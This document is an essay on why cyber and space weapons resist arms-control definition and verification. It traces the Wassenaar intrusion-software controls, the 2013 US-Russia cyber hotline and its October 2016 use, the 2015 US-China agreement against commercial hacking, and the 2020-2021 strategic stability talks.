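In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by Russia and China, signed an agreement on information security in Yekaterinburg. An annex defines an information weapon as the technologies and methods used to wage information war. Information war includes damaging another state's computer systems and manipulating the minds of its population on a large scale to destabilize the state. Another annex lists, among the threats to security, information that harms other countries' political systems or their spiritual, moral and cultural life. Under these definitions, a television broadcast or a social media campaign could be an attack even if it damaged no computers.

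Western governments and lawyers have mostly focused on how cyber operations affect machines and the people who depend on them. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law of war written by experts at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, defined a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Under this definition, copying a file is not an attack, and what a message says is irrelevant.

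Suppose a foreign intelligence service shuts down a power station with malicious code, steals a politician's emails, and publishes them before an election. The definitions in the *Tallinn Manual* and the Yekaterinburg agreement can both cover the shutdown. The *Tallinn Manual* treats the theft as espionage and does not count the publication as an attack, but under the Yekaterinburg agreement the publication could be the most serious of the three acts. American investigators concluded that Russian military intelligence stole and published Democratic Party emails in 2016, which Moscow denied. The approach Washington preferred therefore did not cover one of the most damaging operations against the United States.

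American officials had good reason to exclude content, given the risk of censorship. But Russia's concern was never only about content. Romashkina (2022), writing from a Moscow research institute in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*, ranks cyberattacks on military command systems high among the dangers and also lists interference in the internal affairs of states. The two governments could have discussed attacks on command systems without agreeing about interference.

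### Why code is hard to define

Even governments that leave content aside have trouble saying which programs are weapons. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) distinguishes vulnerabilities, exploits and malware. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that weakens its security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Malware is what an intruder installs after using the exploit to get in. Many countries already criminalize making and spreading malware, but few regulate vulnerabilities or exploits.

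Defenders need exploits too. Most errors in a large program are harmless, and the surest way to prove that one is dangerous is to write code that uses it. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) gives the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that changes what another program does while it is running. Engineers use it to find faults and to repair old software that has no update mechanism, including software that runs physical infrastructure. Malware writers use it to attach their own instructions to somebody else's program. Both use the same library, so an inspector with a complete copy could not tell whether it came from an engineer or a malware writer.

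Inspectors also could not count copies. Suppose two governments agree to keep no more than ten exploits each, and one of them has thirty. It can delete twenty in front of witnesses after saving them on a memory card. Inspectors can rely on seeing a missile launcher destroyed because building another takes a factory and some months, while copying a file takes seconds.

Disclosure weakens cyber weapons far more than it weakens missiles. A government can announce that it has 400 missiles, and they will work as well the next day. If it shows a rival how an exploit works, the rival can fix the flaw in its own systems or tell the manufacturer, who will issue a patch for everyone. The exploit may still work against owners who are slow to install the patch, but it will have lost most of its value against the rival that the disclosure was meant to reassure. The rival could also keep the flaw secret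 and use the exploit itself.

### An export rule that caught defenders

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, tested a definition of this kind. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not. No member can veto another's exports, and each government applies the common control list through its own laws.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their export control list because they were alarmed by companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. According to Just Security, the drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, a spying program whose maker marketed it to secret police agencies.

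The definition covers software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the equipment, software and technology used to create, deliver and direct this software, but not the software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended the distinction. A company would need a licence to sell the server software that plants spyware on phones, but a researcher who found the spyware on a victim's phone could send a sample abroad without one.

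Defenders also build tools that create intrusion software. Bratus and colleagues describe a technique that attacks a program using fragments of its own code. Experienced researchers knew that an attacker could automate it, but manufacturers did not take the danger seriously until researchers built tools that did so and tested them against existing defences. Those tools clearly fell under the controls. The rule exempted debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, but a debugger component sold without its display might not have qualified for the exemption.

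In 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed a regulation to carry out the new controls. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, complained that the definition covered ordinary protective products that hook into a system and modify its code, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The department published answers to 32 frequently asked questions, which drew more complaints. *Cyber surveillance* (2018), by the American law firm Covington, says industry also feared the rule would cover antivirus programs that update themselves. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told companies that the United States would not apply the controls and would ask the other members to change them.

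They did so in 2017, exempting people who report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. Writing in The Hill, Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the renegotiation, called the changes substantial progress. The White House also welcomed them, according to CyberScoop. The United States did not publish its own rule until October 2021 (Federal Register, 2021), with an exception that allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence. The rule's start was delayed until 7 March 2022 (International Trade Insights), more than eight years after the original decision.

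The members repaired the rule by listing activities that needed no licence, rather than by finding a better description of dangerous code. The United States then relied heavily on where the software was going. Both changes made the rule depend less on what the software was and more on what people did with it.

### Technology or interest

One explanation for these failures is that the technology cannot be defined. Britt comes close to this view when he writes that "when a target is defined by fragility, everything is a weapon." Almost any spacecraft that can manoeuvre could wreck a satellite, so a ban wide enough to cover every threat would also cover much of the civilian space industry, and a narrower ban would leave loopholes. Another explanation is that each government chose a definition that covered its rival's weapons but not its own.

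If the technology were the obstacle, governments should have agreed on the clear cases and argued about the borderline ones. But they could not agree even on the clearest case in the table, an interceptor built to destroy missiles from orbit. Nobody had much doubt that it was a weapon in space, and the United States objected because the draft would have banned it. In a 2008 paper, the United States said that further limits on space systems were not in its national security interest, so even a flawless definition would not have changed its position. The paper also presented this as thirty years of consistent policy, overlooking the Carter administration, whose negotiators were seeking a halt to antisatellite tests in 1979.

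The choices of the sponsors, Russia and China, fit the second explanation equally well. Their draft did not cover the ground-launched missile that China had already tested. They could have chosen the wider definition they had described in 2006, which covered weapons aimed at space as well as weapons based there. In their own working paper, they admitted that the dispute might reflect "divergent political, military, security and diplomatic concerns" as well as technical difficulty.

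That paper contains more evidence against the purely technical view. Some governments wanted no definitions at all, and pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty had none and that this had not caused legal disputes. The superpowers could accept the vagueness because the treaty's ban required neither of them to give up much. Nor did a precise definition preserve a rule that members no longer wanted. In 1998 the Wassenaar members controlled "strong" encryption by the length of its key, which anyone could check. Ruohonen and Kimppa report that the European Union abolished controls on encryption exports within its borders in 2000, and that the United States then relaxed its own controls on exports to the EU and some other countries.

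Interest alone does not explain why the rule on intrusion software went wrong. Most of the states that wrote it were allies, and they wanted to stop a fairly small group of companies from selling spyware. They were not trying to protect their own arsenals, since an export rule does not limit what a government may keep. Yet the rule also covered the work of their own defenders, and they needed four years to correct the mistake. The companies that objected had money at stake, but independent researchers with no products to sell had made much the same technical argument a year before the American proposal.

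In space, national interests were probably the main obstacle, and both sides drew arguments from the technology. In cyber, the technology made agreement difficult even among friendly states. National interests made agreement between rivals still less likely, though each side seems to have based its definition at least as much on its fears as on its advantages. A government that worried about losing control of public opinion wanted to restrict content, while one that relied more than others on computer networks worried about the networks.

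### What inspectors would have to see

Governments could live with an imperfect definition if they had a good way to check what their rivals possessed. Such a check has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the inspecting country in a war. Counting missile launchers from orbit in the 1970s met both conditions fairly well, because satellite photographs showed how many silos a country had but gave away little about how to defeat the missiles inside them.

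To tell whether a satellite was a weapon, inspectors would have to examine it closely before launch. They might then learn how much detail its cameras capture, which frequencies it uses and where it is easiest to damage. Su considers such inspections unrealistic because space programmes are so secret. The American paper of 2008 noted that Russian officials had called verification of an antisatellite ban unrealistic a year earlier. Russia still saw no reason to delay a treaty, and its Foreign Ministry (2012) said that verification could go into the treaty or into a later protocol.

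Looking at satellites from outside would give away less. Britt describes PAXSAT A, a study that proposed using four inspection satellites to work out what other spacecraft were for. Nobody has built such a system. It would depend on weapons looking like weapons, but a state could disguise one if it accepted the extra weight and cost. An inspection satellite is itself ambiguous, because it must come close to its subject, as an attacker would. Gleason and Hays (2020) do not class such spacecraft as weapons but accept that they could be used destructively.

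Technical progress has made this form of checking more promising. According to Reitmann, specialists at a 2025 workshop told diplomats that the ability to analyse the characteristics and condition of objects in orbit had improved far more than most diplomats realized. This will help show what a satellite can do, but not what its owner intends.

There may be no level of inspection that could detect a weapon made of computer code without exposing the inspected state's weaknesses. A government would have to open all its military and intelligence networks to prove that it held no weapon against a rival's power grid, and inspectors would learn where those networks were vulnerable. A less intrusive inspection would miss a weapon stored as a file on a memory card. Romashkina, who favours agreements on cyber security, concedes that the problems of verifying limits on cyber weapons "may seem insoluble".

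### Defining acts instead of weapons

A common reply is that governments should ban conduct rather than equipment. Britt recommends this for tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris, which several governments have promised since 2022 not to conduct. Other countries can see when such a test happens, how it was done and where the missile came from, without having to look inside a satellite or decide whether a missile is meant for defence. The PPWT's supporters have claimed the same advantage for their draft. Slides by Liu Wei describe it as "banning the behaviors rather than the weapon itself". This is true of the draft's promise not to use force, but its ban on placing weapons in orbit still depends on knowing which objects are weapons.

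The choice of which acts to restrict can also favour one side. Under the European Union's draft code of conduct, states would have resolved to avoid any action that damaged or destroyed space objects, with exceptions for safety, for reducing debris and for uses of force that the UN Charter permits. The code did not distinguish between a state's own satellites and those of others, so Su concludes that it would have restricted destructive tests with ground-launched missiles. It would not have stopped states from stationing interceptors in orbit. The PPWT would have almost the reverse effect. Su warns that the code would have left other states worrying about how to offset a missile defence in space. The safety exception would probably also have covered the American interception of a satellite in 2008, which Washington justified by the danger from the satellite's toxic fuel.

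Rules about acts work best when the act is visible. A satellite that stops working may have been hit by a laser or may have failed on its own, and Britt points out that its operator often has no sensor to show which. Satellites in crowded orbits also jam each other by accident. A rule against deliberate interference is easy to write, but a government accused of breaking it can plausibly blame a fault or a busy frequency.

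Romashkina proposes a rule of this kind for cyber operations, a political commitment by Russia and the United States not to attack each other's strategic control systems. It would need no list of forbidden programs, and both governments have a strong interest in keeping those systems working. But operators would still struggle to tell preparation for an attack from spying. A ban on entering command networks for any reason would be easier to judge, because finding an intruder would establish a breach. It would also forbid espionage against nuclear forces, though, and neither government is likely to give that espionage up.

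## The 2013 American–Russian cyber measures and the Chinese agreement of 2015

On 17 June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland, Presidents Obama and Putin announced American–Russian cyber measures that required neither a definition of a weapon nor an inspection. Ten days earlier, a group of UN experts had agreed that international law applies to cyberspace. The measures gave officials three ways to contact each other about an incident, but did not limit what either government could do to the other's networks. In September 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to such a limit, promising that neither government would steal commercial secrets through computer networks.

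### Three links between Washington and Moscow

The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) described its subject as "threats to or in the use of" ICT. The phrase was broad enough to cover both the American concern with networks and the Russian concern with content. Because the measures only opened lines of communication, the two governments did not have to agree on which threats counted.

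The first link joined the two countries' computer emergency response teams, the technicians who help organizations deal with intrusions. The American team, US-CERT, belonged to the Department of Homeland Security. The White House fact sheet issued with the statement, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, refers to the other team only as "its counterpart in Russia". The teams were to continually exchange details of malware and other signs of attack that seemed to come from each other's territory, so that each could protect its country's critical systems before an attack did much damage.

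For more serious incidents, the presidents authorized a new use of the line between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs). Duty officers staff the American end at the State Department and the Russian end at the Defence Ministry. When the line opened in 1988 it carried faxes, encrypted with keys stored on floppy disks, and it has carried encrypted email since 1995, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the blog Electrospaces. Either government could now use it for "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern". The duty officers pass these inquiries to the responsible agency and return its reply, so that neither government mistakes an accident or a crime for an attack by the other. The officers were already exchanging arms control notices this way, so they would not have to learn a new system during a crisis.

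The third link was a secure telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, the body that advises the president on defence and security. It was to be part of the existing presidential hotline and would be used to manage a crisis that a cyber incident had already started. The two officials ranked below the presidents but knew the subject and could speak on their behalf. In June 2013 the first two links were ready or authorized, but the presidents had only told their staffs to set up the third.

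Suppose malware stops the pumps on an American gas pipeline in January, and investigators trace its commands to a server in St Petersburg. US-CERT sends its Russian counterpart the server's address and a description of the code. The Russian technicians might disconnect the server and report that a criminal gang had rented it, which could end the matter.

If they do not answer, and the same code turns up in a network serving American early warning radars, American officials have to consider whether the Russian armed forces are preparing an attack. The NRRC in Washington sends Moscow a formal inquiry, describing the incident and asking what the Russian government knows about it. If American commanders start discussing retaliation before a reply arrives, the White House coordinator can telephone the deputy secretary to ask about the incident directly and explain what the United States is about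 to do.

All three links depend on the other government answering honestly. If a Russian agency had planted the code, US-CERT would mainly have been telling that agency which of its tools the Americans had found. The links are more useful when the other government is innocent, or when it wants to stop an operation that has gone further than it intended.

Commentators at the time expected little more than this. Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), a post on a legal blog, pointed out that the measures restrained neither espionage nor the development of more powerful cyber weapons, and that confidence-building measures had a mixed record in arms control. It described the agreement as a test of whether such methods could be carried over to cyberspace. Van Epps, an American army officer who had been studying relations with Russia at a research centre in Germany, called the agreement a modest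 but important symbolic first step.

### The working group and the break over Crimea

Obama and Putin also created a working group to assess new threats and propose joint measures against them. They wanted to set it up within a month and have it start work immediately, but it first met five months later, in Washington on 21 and 22 November. In the meantime, Russia had given asylum to Edward Snowden, who had disclosed secret American surveillance programmes.

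Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, chaired the meeting. The new telephone line connected their two posts, so the officials who might have to use it in a crisis had now met. Andrey Krutskikh, who had chaired the first two UN expert groups, coordinated the Russian side. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* (2013), the delegations spent much of their time on how to implement the three links, and also discussed norms, crime and defence. The statement described the links as a way to "enhance strategic stability" by reducing tensions over ICT. The delegations agreed to keep meeting regularly.

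Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 ended that schedule. The working group was one of 21 in the Bilateral Presidential Commission, and RFE/RL reported that the United States suspended its participation in the commission. The State Department described a narrower step, saying it had "temporarily suspended several projects" under the commission and was moving their funding to Ukraine, according to Interfax's *U.S. suspends several cooperation projects with Russia, diverts funding to Ukraine* (2014). The cyber group was among those halted, since Digital Watch's *US and Russia meet in Geneva for cybersecurity talks* reports that Washington froze the cyber cooperation that year.

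The NRRC line stayed open. It was based on a 1987 agreement, and both governments still needed it for notices about their nuclear forces, so a government that closed it to punish the other would also have lost something. Officials still met occasionally outside the commission, and experts from both countries helped write the 2015 UN norms.

In April 2016 Daniel met Klimashin's successor, Sergey Buravlyov, in Geneva for two days of talks. The State Department insisted beforehand that this was "not a restart" of the working group, but said that the two sides would review the 2013 measures, according to SC Magazine's *U.S., Russian officials to meet this week on cybersecurity issues, State Dept*. Both delegations were large. The American one included the FBI and the National Intelligence Council, and the Russian one included the Federal Security Service (FSB). TASS, the Russian state news agency,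 reported that the two sides discussed how to exchange information more efficiently through the 2013 channels and agreed to step up practical cooperation. A 2018 American indictment alleges that Russian military intelligence officers had entered the Democratic National Committee's network three days before the talks began.

### The messages of October 2016

American officials had warned Moscow several times about interference in the presidential election before they used the cyber channel. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. On 4 August 2016 the director of the CIA, John Brennan, raised the matter in a call with the head of the FSB, who denied it. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in Hangzhou on 5 September and deliberately left the consequences vague. On 7 October, the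 day the American government first publicly blamed Russia for the theft of emails, the national security adviser, Susan Rice, handed the Russian ambassador a written message from Obama to Putin that described economic penalties far heavier than any Russia had yet faced. Putin replied about a week later with a denial and a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power.

The message through the cyber channel followed on 31 October, eight days before the election. It went over the NRRC line, on a template designed for crisis communication, according to press accounts quoted by VOA. The system sends emails with attachments, though some reports described the message as a call on the "red phone". A senior American official gave NBC News part of the text, which NBC Philadelphia published: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." Washington added that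 it would hold Russia to those standards. The UN experts had avoided naming the law of armed conflict the year before.

The Senate committee found that the message referred to the public accusation of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems. The United States later sent more technical information about the activity. The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. In its reply, Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

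Neither government had previously used the channel, which the presidents had announced more than three years earlier. Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not raising its complaints through official channels, and Rice wanted to answer that objection. She did not consider using the channel an escalation. The White House believed Obama had already delivered the warning in person in September.

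Russian officials give a different account of the exchange. Nikolai Murashov, deputy head of the FSB's centre for computer incidents, said in December 2018 that the first American request came on 31 October and that his agency gave specific answers to it and later ones, according to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence* (2018) reported that he called the reply an "exhaustive answer" and said Moscow had sent it before Donald Trump took office. A year later, at a press appearance in Washington with the secretary of state, Foreign Minister Lavrov complained that Russia had repeatedly asked the United States for facts and got "zero response" (*Secretary Michael R. Pompeo and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov*, 2019).

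Lavrov's complaint does not fit well with the technical information that the committee found in the American messages. Both accounts could be partly true if Washington sent details such as server addresses and Moscow wanted proof of who had used them. American agencies would have been reluctant to supply that proof, because it might have exposed how they got it. They also had reason for caution because the United States was in effect sending its evidence to one of the agencies it held responsible. Murashov said that his centre had analysed the American data, and the centre belongs to the FSB, which Obama sanctioned on 29 December 2016 for the interference.

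Russia offered to publish the whole correspondence from October 2016 to November 2017, and Lavrov said the Trump administration had refused. The Jakarta Post's *How absurd Russia's cyberattack on US* (2019), an article arguing Moscow's case, took the refusal as a sign that the Americans were unsure of their position. Its author also complained that leading American news outlets had shown interest in the article and then turned it down. Without the full correspondence, outsiders cannot tell how specific either side was.

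### What the channel achieved

If the channel was meant to stop the interference, it failed. The Senate committee found that after the warnings Russia kept publishing stolen emails, running covert social media campaigns and probing state voting systems until election day. In the last days before the vote, around the time the NRRC message arrived or soon after, Russian military intelligence sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organizations in Florida.

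Some American officials thought at the time that Russia had eased off, but they credited other warnings. Obama said he had seen no further tampering after he told Putin in September to "cut it out", according to DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* (2016). The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that Russia had curtailed its activity after the public accusation of 7 October, CyberScoop reported. Victoria Nuland, the State Department official responsible for Russia, later thought that the campaign had slowed after September and then accelerated in October, according to Zengerle's Reuters report *Obama's lack of response may have emboldened Russia election meddling* (2018). Daniel (2018), in *U.S. Response to Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Elections*, told the Senate that his staff had detected no significant malicious activity on election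 day. His written testimony does not mention the hotline, although he had been at the American end of the telephone line.

But the 2013 links were not designed to stop a government from acting deliberately. In *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue that such measures could reduce some of the pressures that turn cyber incidents into crises. Their argument concerns escalation that neither side wants. If the American agencies were right, Russia's leaders knew what their officers were doing, and a better hotline would not have changed their minds. President Carter's 1979 message about Afghanistan had the same limitation.

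The channel carried a message and brought back a reply, which is more than anyone can show for the UN's directory of contacts. A more generous view is that it did the limited job of carrying a clear warning, but it is doubtful that the warning was clear. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled", because it drew no bright line and named no consequences, and described the Russian answer as non-committal. The note that Rice had handed over three weeks earlier was more specific. The 31 October message is better described as a formal complaint, and Moscow replied with a formal denial.

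The Electrospaces post also argued that the NRRC line was the wrong channel for a political warning, since its purpose was to exchange technical information about intrusions that a government might mistake for an attack. The post considered a call between foreign ministers more suitable in principle, but noted that officials prefer to write when every word matters and that the presidential hotline would have seemed too dramatic. The objection is only partly right. The 2013 fact sheet assigned technical data to the emergency response teams and reserved the NRRC line for inquiries about incidents "of national concern", which the scanning of election systems plainly was. The line was therefore suitable for inquiring about the scanning, but not for stating that the United States would hold Russia to the law of armed conflict.

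The official who criticized the message to NBC also did some damage. emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016), a post on an American blog about intelligence, found the leak alarming because a crisis line depends on trust. A government that expects its replies to be leaked will write them with the public in mind. Russia's later campaign to publish the correspondence suggests that Moscow, too, came to value the exchange mainly for use in a public argument.

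The line survived the quarrel, and by Lavrov's dates the correspondence continued for almost ten months after Trump's inauguration. In September 2020 Putin proposed a programme of cyber cooperation to the United States. *Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation* (Putin, 2020) called for the two countries "to restore" their high-level dialogue and "to maintain" the channels between the NRRCs and other agencies. The verbs imply that the channels still existed but the regular dialogue did not. The two governments held new cyber consultations only in 2021. American and Russian specialists writing together for Russia Matters in 2021 thought mistrust still ruled out a binding agreement, and recommended more confidence-building measures and talks between experts outside government.

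### The promise between Obama and Xi

Unlike the measures with Russia, the agreement with China grew out of a dispute over commercial theft. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing designs, prices and negotiating plans and passing them to competitors. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing economic sanctions. About two weeks before his state visit to Washington that September, Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

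On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its own companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, and to investigate cybercrime from their territory as far as their laws allowed. Both welcomed the norms that the UN expert group had completed that summer, and they set up a group of senior officials to discuss norms further.

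The promise depends on what a government does with the stolen information. Suppose a Chinese military hacker copies the plans of an American jet engine. The agreement allows this as ordinary espionage if the Chinese air force uses the plans to work out how fast an American fighter can climb, but China breaks its promise if a state-owned manufacturer uses them to build a competing engine. The distinction suited the United States, whose agencies spied on foreign companies but said they did not pass the results to American ones. It also meant the agreement did not cover the theft of some 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, for which Clapper had named China the leading suspect that June.

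| | United States and Russia, 2013 | United States and China, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on conduct | None | No theft of business secrets for commercial gain |
| Hotline | NRRC messages about serious incidents, and a telephone line for crises | A line for raising requests for help that had run into difficulty |
| Regular meetings | A working group, frozen in 2014 | A dialogue at ministerial level, planned for twice a year |
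| Penalty in view | None | American sanctions |

The American–Chinese hotline had a narrower purpose than the Russian links. If the FBI asked the Chinese police for a server's records and the request got stuck, American officials could use the line to raise it at a higher level. This suited crimes that both governments wanted to solve but helped little when the suspected thief worked for one of them. Ministers met three times under the 2015 agreement before Obama left office, in December 2015 and in June and December 2016. In October 2017 the Trump administration and China reaffirmed its commitments in a new dialogue on law enforcement.

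### Why Chinese intrusions fell

The 2015 agreement with China is unusual among cyber measures because private companies were counting intrusions before and after it. In June 2016 the security company FireEye published a review of 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 successful break-ins by these groups in February 2013, but by May 2016 the monthly count was below ten.

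The decline began in the middle of 2014, however, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one of several causes, not the turning point. It cited the publicity Chinese hackers had received since 2013, when its subsidiary Mandiant traced a large campaign to an army unit in Shanghai, and the American indictments and threats of sanctions. It also cited changes inside China, where Xi was tightening his control over the armed forces and, at the end of 2015, moved their cyber units into a new organization, the Strategic Support Force. Officers who had been stealing secrets for companies on the side would have found this harder under closer supervision.

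Part of the fall may also have been only apparent. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it observed that the remaining ones were more focused. Hackers whose methods had been made public had reason to become more careful. The figures also included espionage that the agreement allowed, so they do not measure compliance directly. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter several American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the day after it.

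The agreement probably had some effect. American intelligence agencies told Congress in February 2018 that Chinese cyber activity was still well below its level before September 2015, so the drop was not just a pause for Xi's visit. But it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of the sanctions threat that produced it. Even if the written terms added little, Washington had persuaded Beijing to publicly accept a distinction it had not previously recognized, between commercial theft and other spying.

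By the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its 2015 commitment. In November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. On 20 December American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and with breaking into firms that managed other companies' networks. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the activity violated China's commitment. Britain and other allies also condemned the hacking, while China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations fabricated.

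The Trump administration made its charge during a trade war, when evidence of Chinese theft helped to justify tariffs, and no court has tried the two men. Even so, the indictment is hard to reconcile with full compliance. Prosecutors alleged that the campaign against the network managers began in 2014 and continued while the agreement was supposed to be working. They linked the two men to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, whereas the five men charged in 2014 had been soldiers. Some of the measured fall may therefore have occurred because the work moved from army units to hackers who were better at hiding it.

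## Cyber and space in the strategic stability dialogues, 2020–2026

On 27 July 2020, American and Russian officials met in Vienna for their first formal talks on space security since 2013. A year later, Presidents Biden and Putin launched a strategic stability dialogue that covered nuclear weapons, space and cyber operations. It came closer than any earlier dialogue to putting both space and cyber operations on a nuclear agenda, but it lasted only eight months.

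### The space exchange of July 2020

The Vienna meeting grew out of a conversation that January between Christopher Ford, the American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, and Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister. In June the two governments had agreed to form three working groups, one on space systems, as Reif and Bugos reported in *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2021). Another group covered verification, and the third covered nuclear warheads and doctrine. The American delegation to the space talks included the head of the Space Force's operations command, and Russia sent officials from its Defence Ministry and space agency.

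Ford set out Washington's aims beforehand in the US State Department's *Briefing With Assistant Secretary for International Security and Nonproliferation* (2020). He wanted to explore a direct channel between American and Russian satellite operators. If a Russian inspection satellite drifted towards an American warning satellite, for example, the American operators could ask what it was doing before their commanders assumed it was attacking. He also wanted states to affirm that the law of armed conflict applies in space, as he believed they had already done for cyberspace. He exaggerated the precedent, since the UN's cyber experts had not yet agreed to name that law in a report.

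The timing was awkward because, according to the US Space Command, a Russian satellite had fired a projectile in orbit on 15 July. Washington called this a weapons test, while Moscow said the mission was to inspect another spacecraft. Ford accused Russia of hypocrisy for testing such a weapon while campaigning for the PPWT, the treaty against weapons in space that it had drafted with China. He rejected the draft for much the same reasons Washington had given in 2008.

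The delegations talked for more than 13 hours. Both were interested in better communication about space operations, according to a State Department statement that TASS published, but they did not announce a channel for it. Officials held another closed session on space by video in March 2021.

### Russia's "security equation" and the American list

When Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021, they had already extended New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each country's deployed long-range nuclear warheads at 1,550. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, so they had until 5 February 2026 to agree on a successor. In their *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021), they promised an "integrated" dialogue to prepare for "future arms control and risk reduction measures". The three-paragraph text mentions neither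 space nor cyber operations. Biden said they would find out within six months to a year whether they had a dialogue "that matters".

Russia wanted to discuss everything that affected strategic stability, including non-nuclear and defensive weapons. Ryabkov called this a new "security equation". For example, suppose each country has 1,500 long-range warheads, and an American nuclear attack would leave Russia with 300. If accurate non-nuclear missiles could destroy another 100 on the ground, and interceptors could stop 100 more in flight, only 100 would reach their targets. The two countries would still appear equal under a treaty that counted only nuclear warheads.

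Russia wanted the dialogue to cover space because the United States might put interceptors there. In *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's remarks*, from December 2020, Ryabkov linked American plans for missile defence in space with plans to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, which he said revived the logic of a disarming first strike. The American diplomats preferred to talk about debris. After the dialogue's first round, on 28 July 2021, Ryabkov complained in Interfax's *Deputy Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov* (2021) that "space junk" was only one part of a much larger subject. He wanted to discuss the PPWT, but Washington still refused.

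The American list consisted mainly of Russian nuclear weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, wanted to keep New START's limits, extend them to new kinds of intercontinental weapon, and cover every warhead, including those on shorter-range weapons. New START already covered some of Russia's newest missiles, but not Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, or Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It also left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. American officials put these at between 1,000 and 2,000, according to Saalman's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said before the summit that whether to add space or cyber was "something to be determined".

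Each government therefore wanted limits on weapons that the other was reluctant to discuss. Ryabkov told Interfax that Russia had built its new systems because the United States had left the ABM Treaty, and that it would not restrict them without American concessions. Washington resisted negotiating over missile defence, and even a president willing to limit it would have struggled to win the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. A similar link between offensive weapons and missile defence had held up the missile treaties in the 1980s, although Ryabkov was now open to a package of several agreements, some legally binding and others political.

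### "Capabilities and actions with strategic effects"

At their second meeting, on 30 September 2021, the delegations set up two working groups. The Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control would probably consider what should follow New START. The Working Group on Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects had a vaguer title, which allowed both governments to raise the subjects that New START left out.

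The group's title shifted attention from types of weapons to their effects. A conventional missile accurate enough to destroy a silo would qualify, as would a cyber operation that disabled an early warning system. The word "actions" also covered conduct, which suited cyber and space, where governments had failed to agree on what counts as a weapon. Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, expected the group to consider long-range conventional missiles, hypersonic weapons and tactical nuclear weapons. Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, added unmanned systems and the overall balance of forces between the two countries and their allies.

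In *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue*, Tomero (2021), a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, listed the risks from space and cyber technologies among the dialogue's regular subjects. She added that attacks using these technologies are hard to interpret because the victim may not know who is responsible or whether the damage is permanent. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, which gave the dialogue another space issue to discuss.

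But almost anything a great power does can have strategic effects. On 10 December, with Russian troops gathering near Ukraine, Ryabkov said one set of "actions with strategic effects" should be security guarantees for Russia through "the non-advancement of NATO to the east". The wording was broad enough to cover not only satellites and computer networks but also the future of NATO, which arms control officials could not settle. By mid-December the newspaper Kommersant had reported who would lead the groups, but neither had announced any results.

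### Cyber consultations between the security councils

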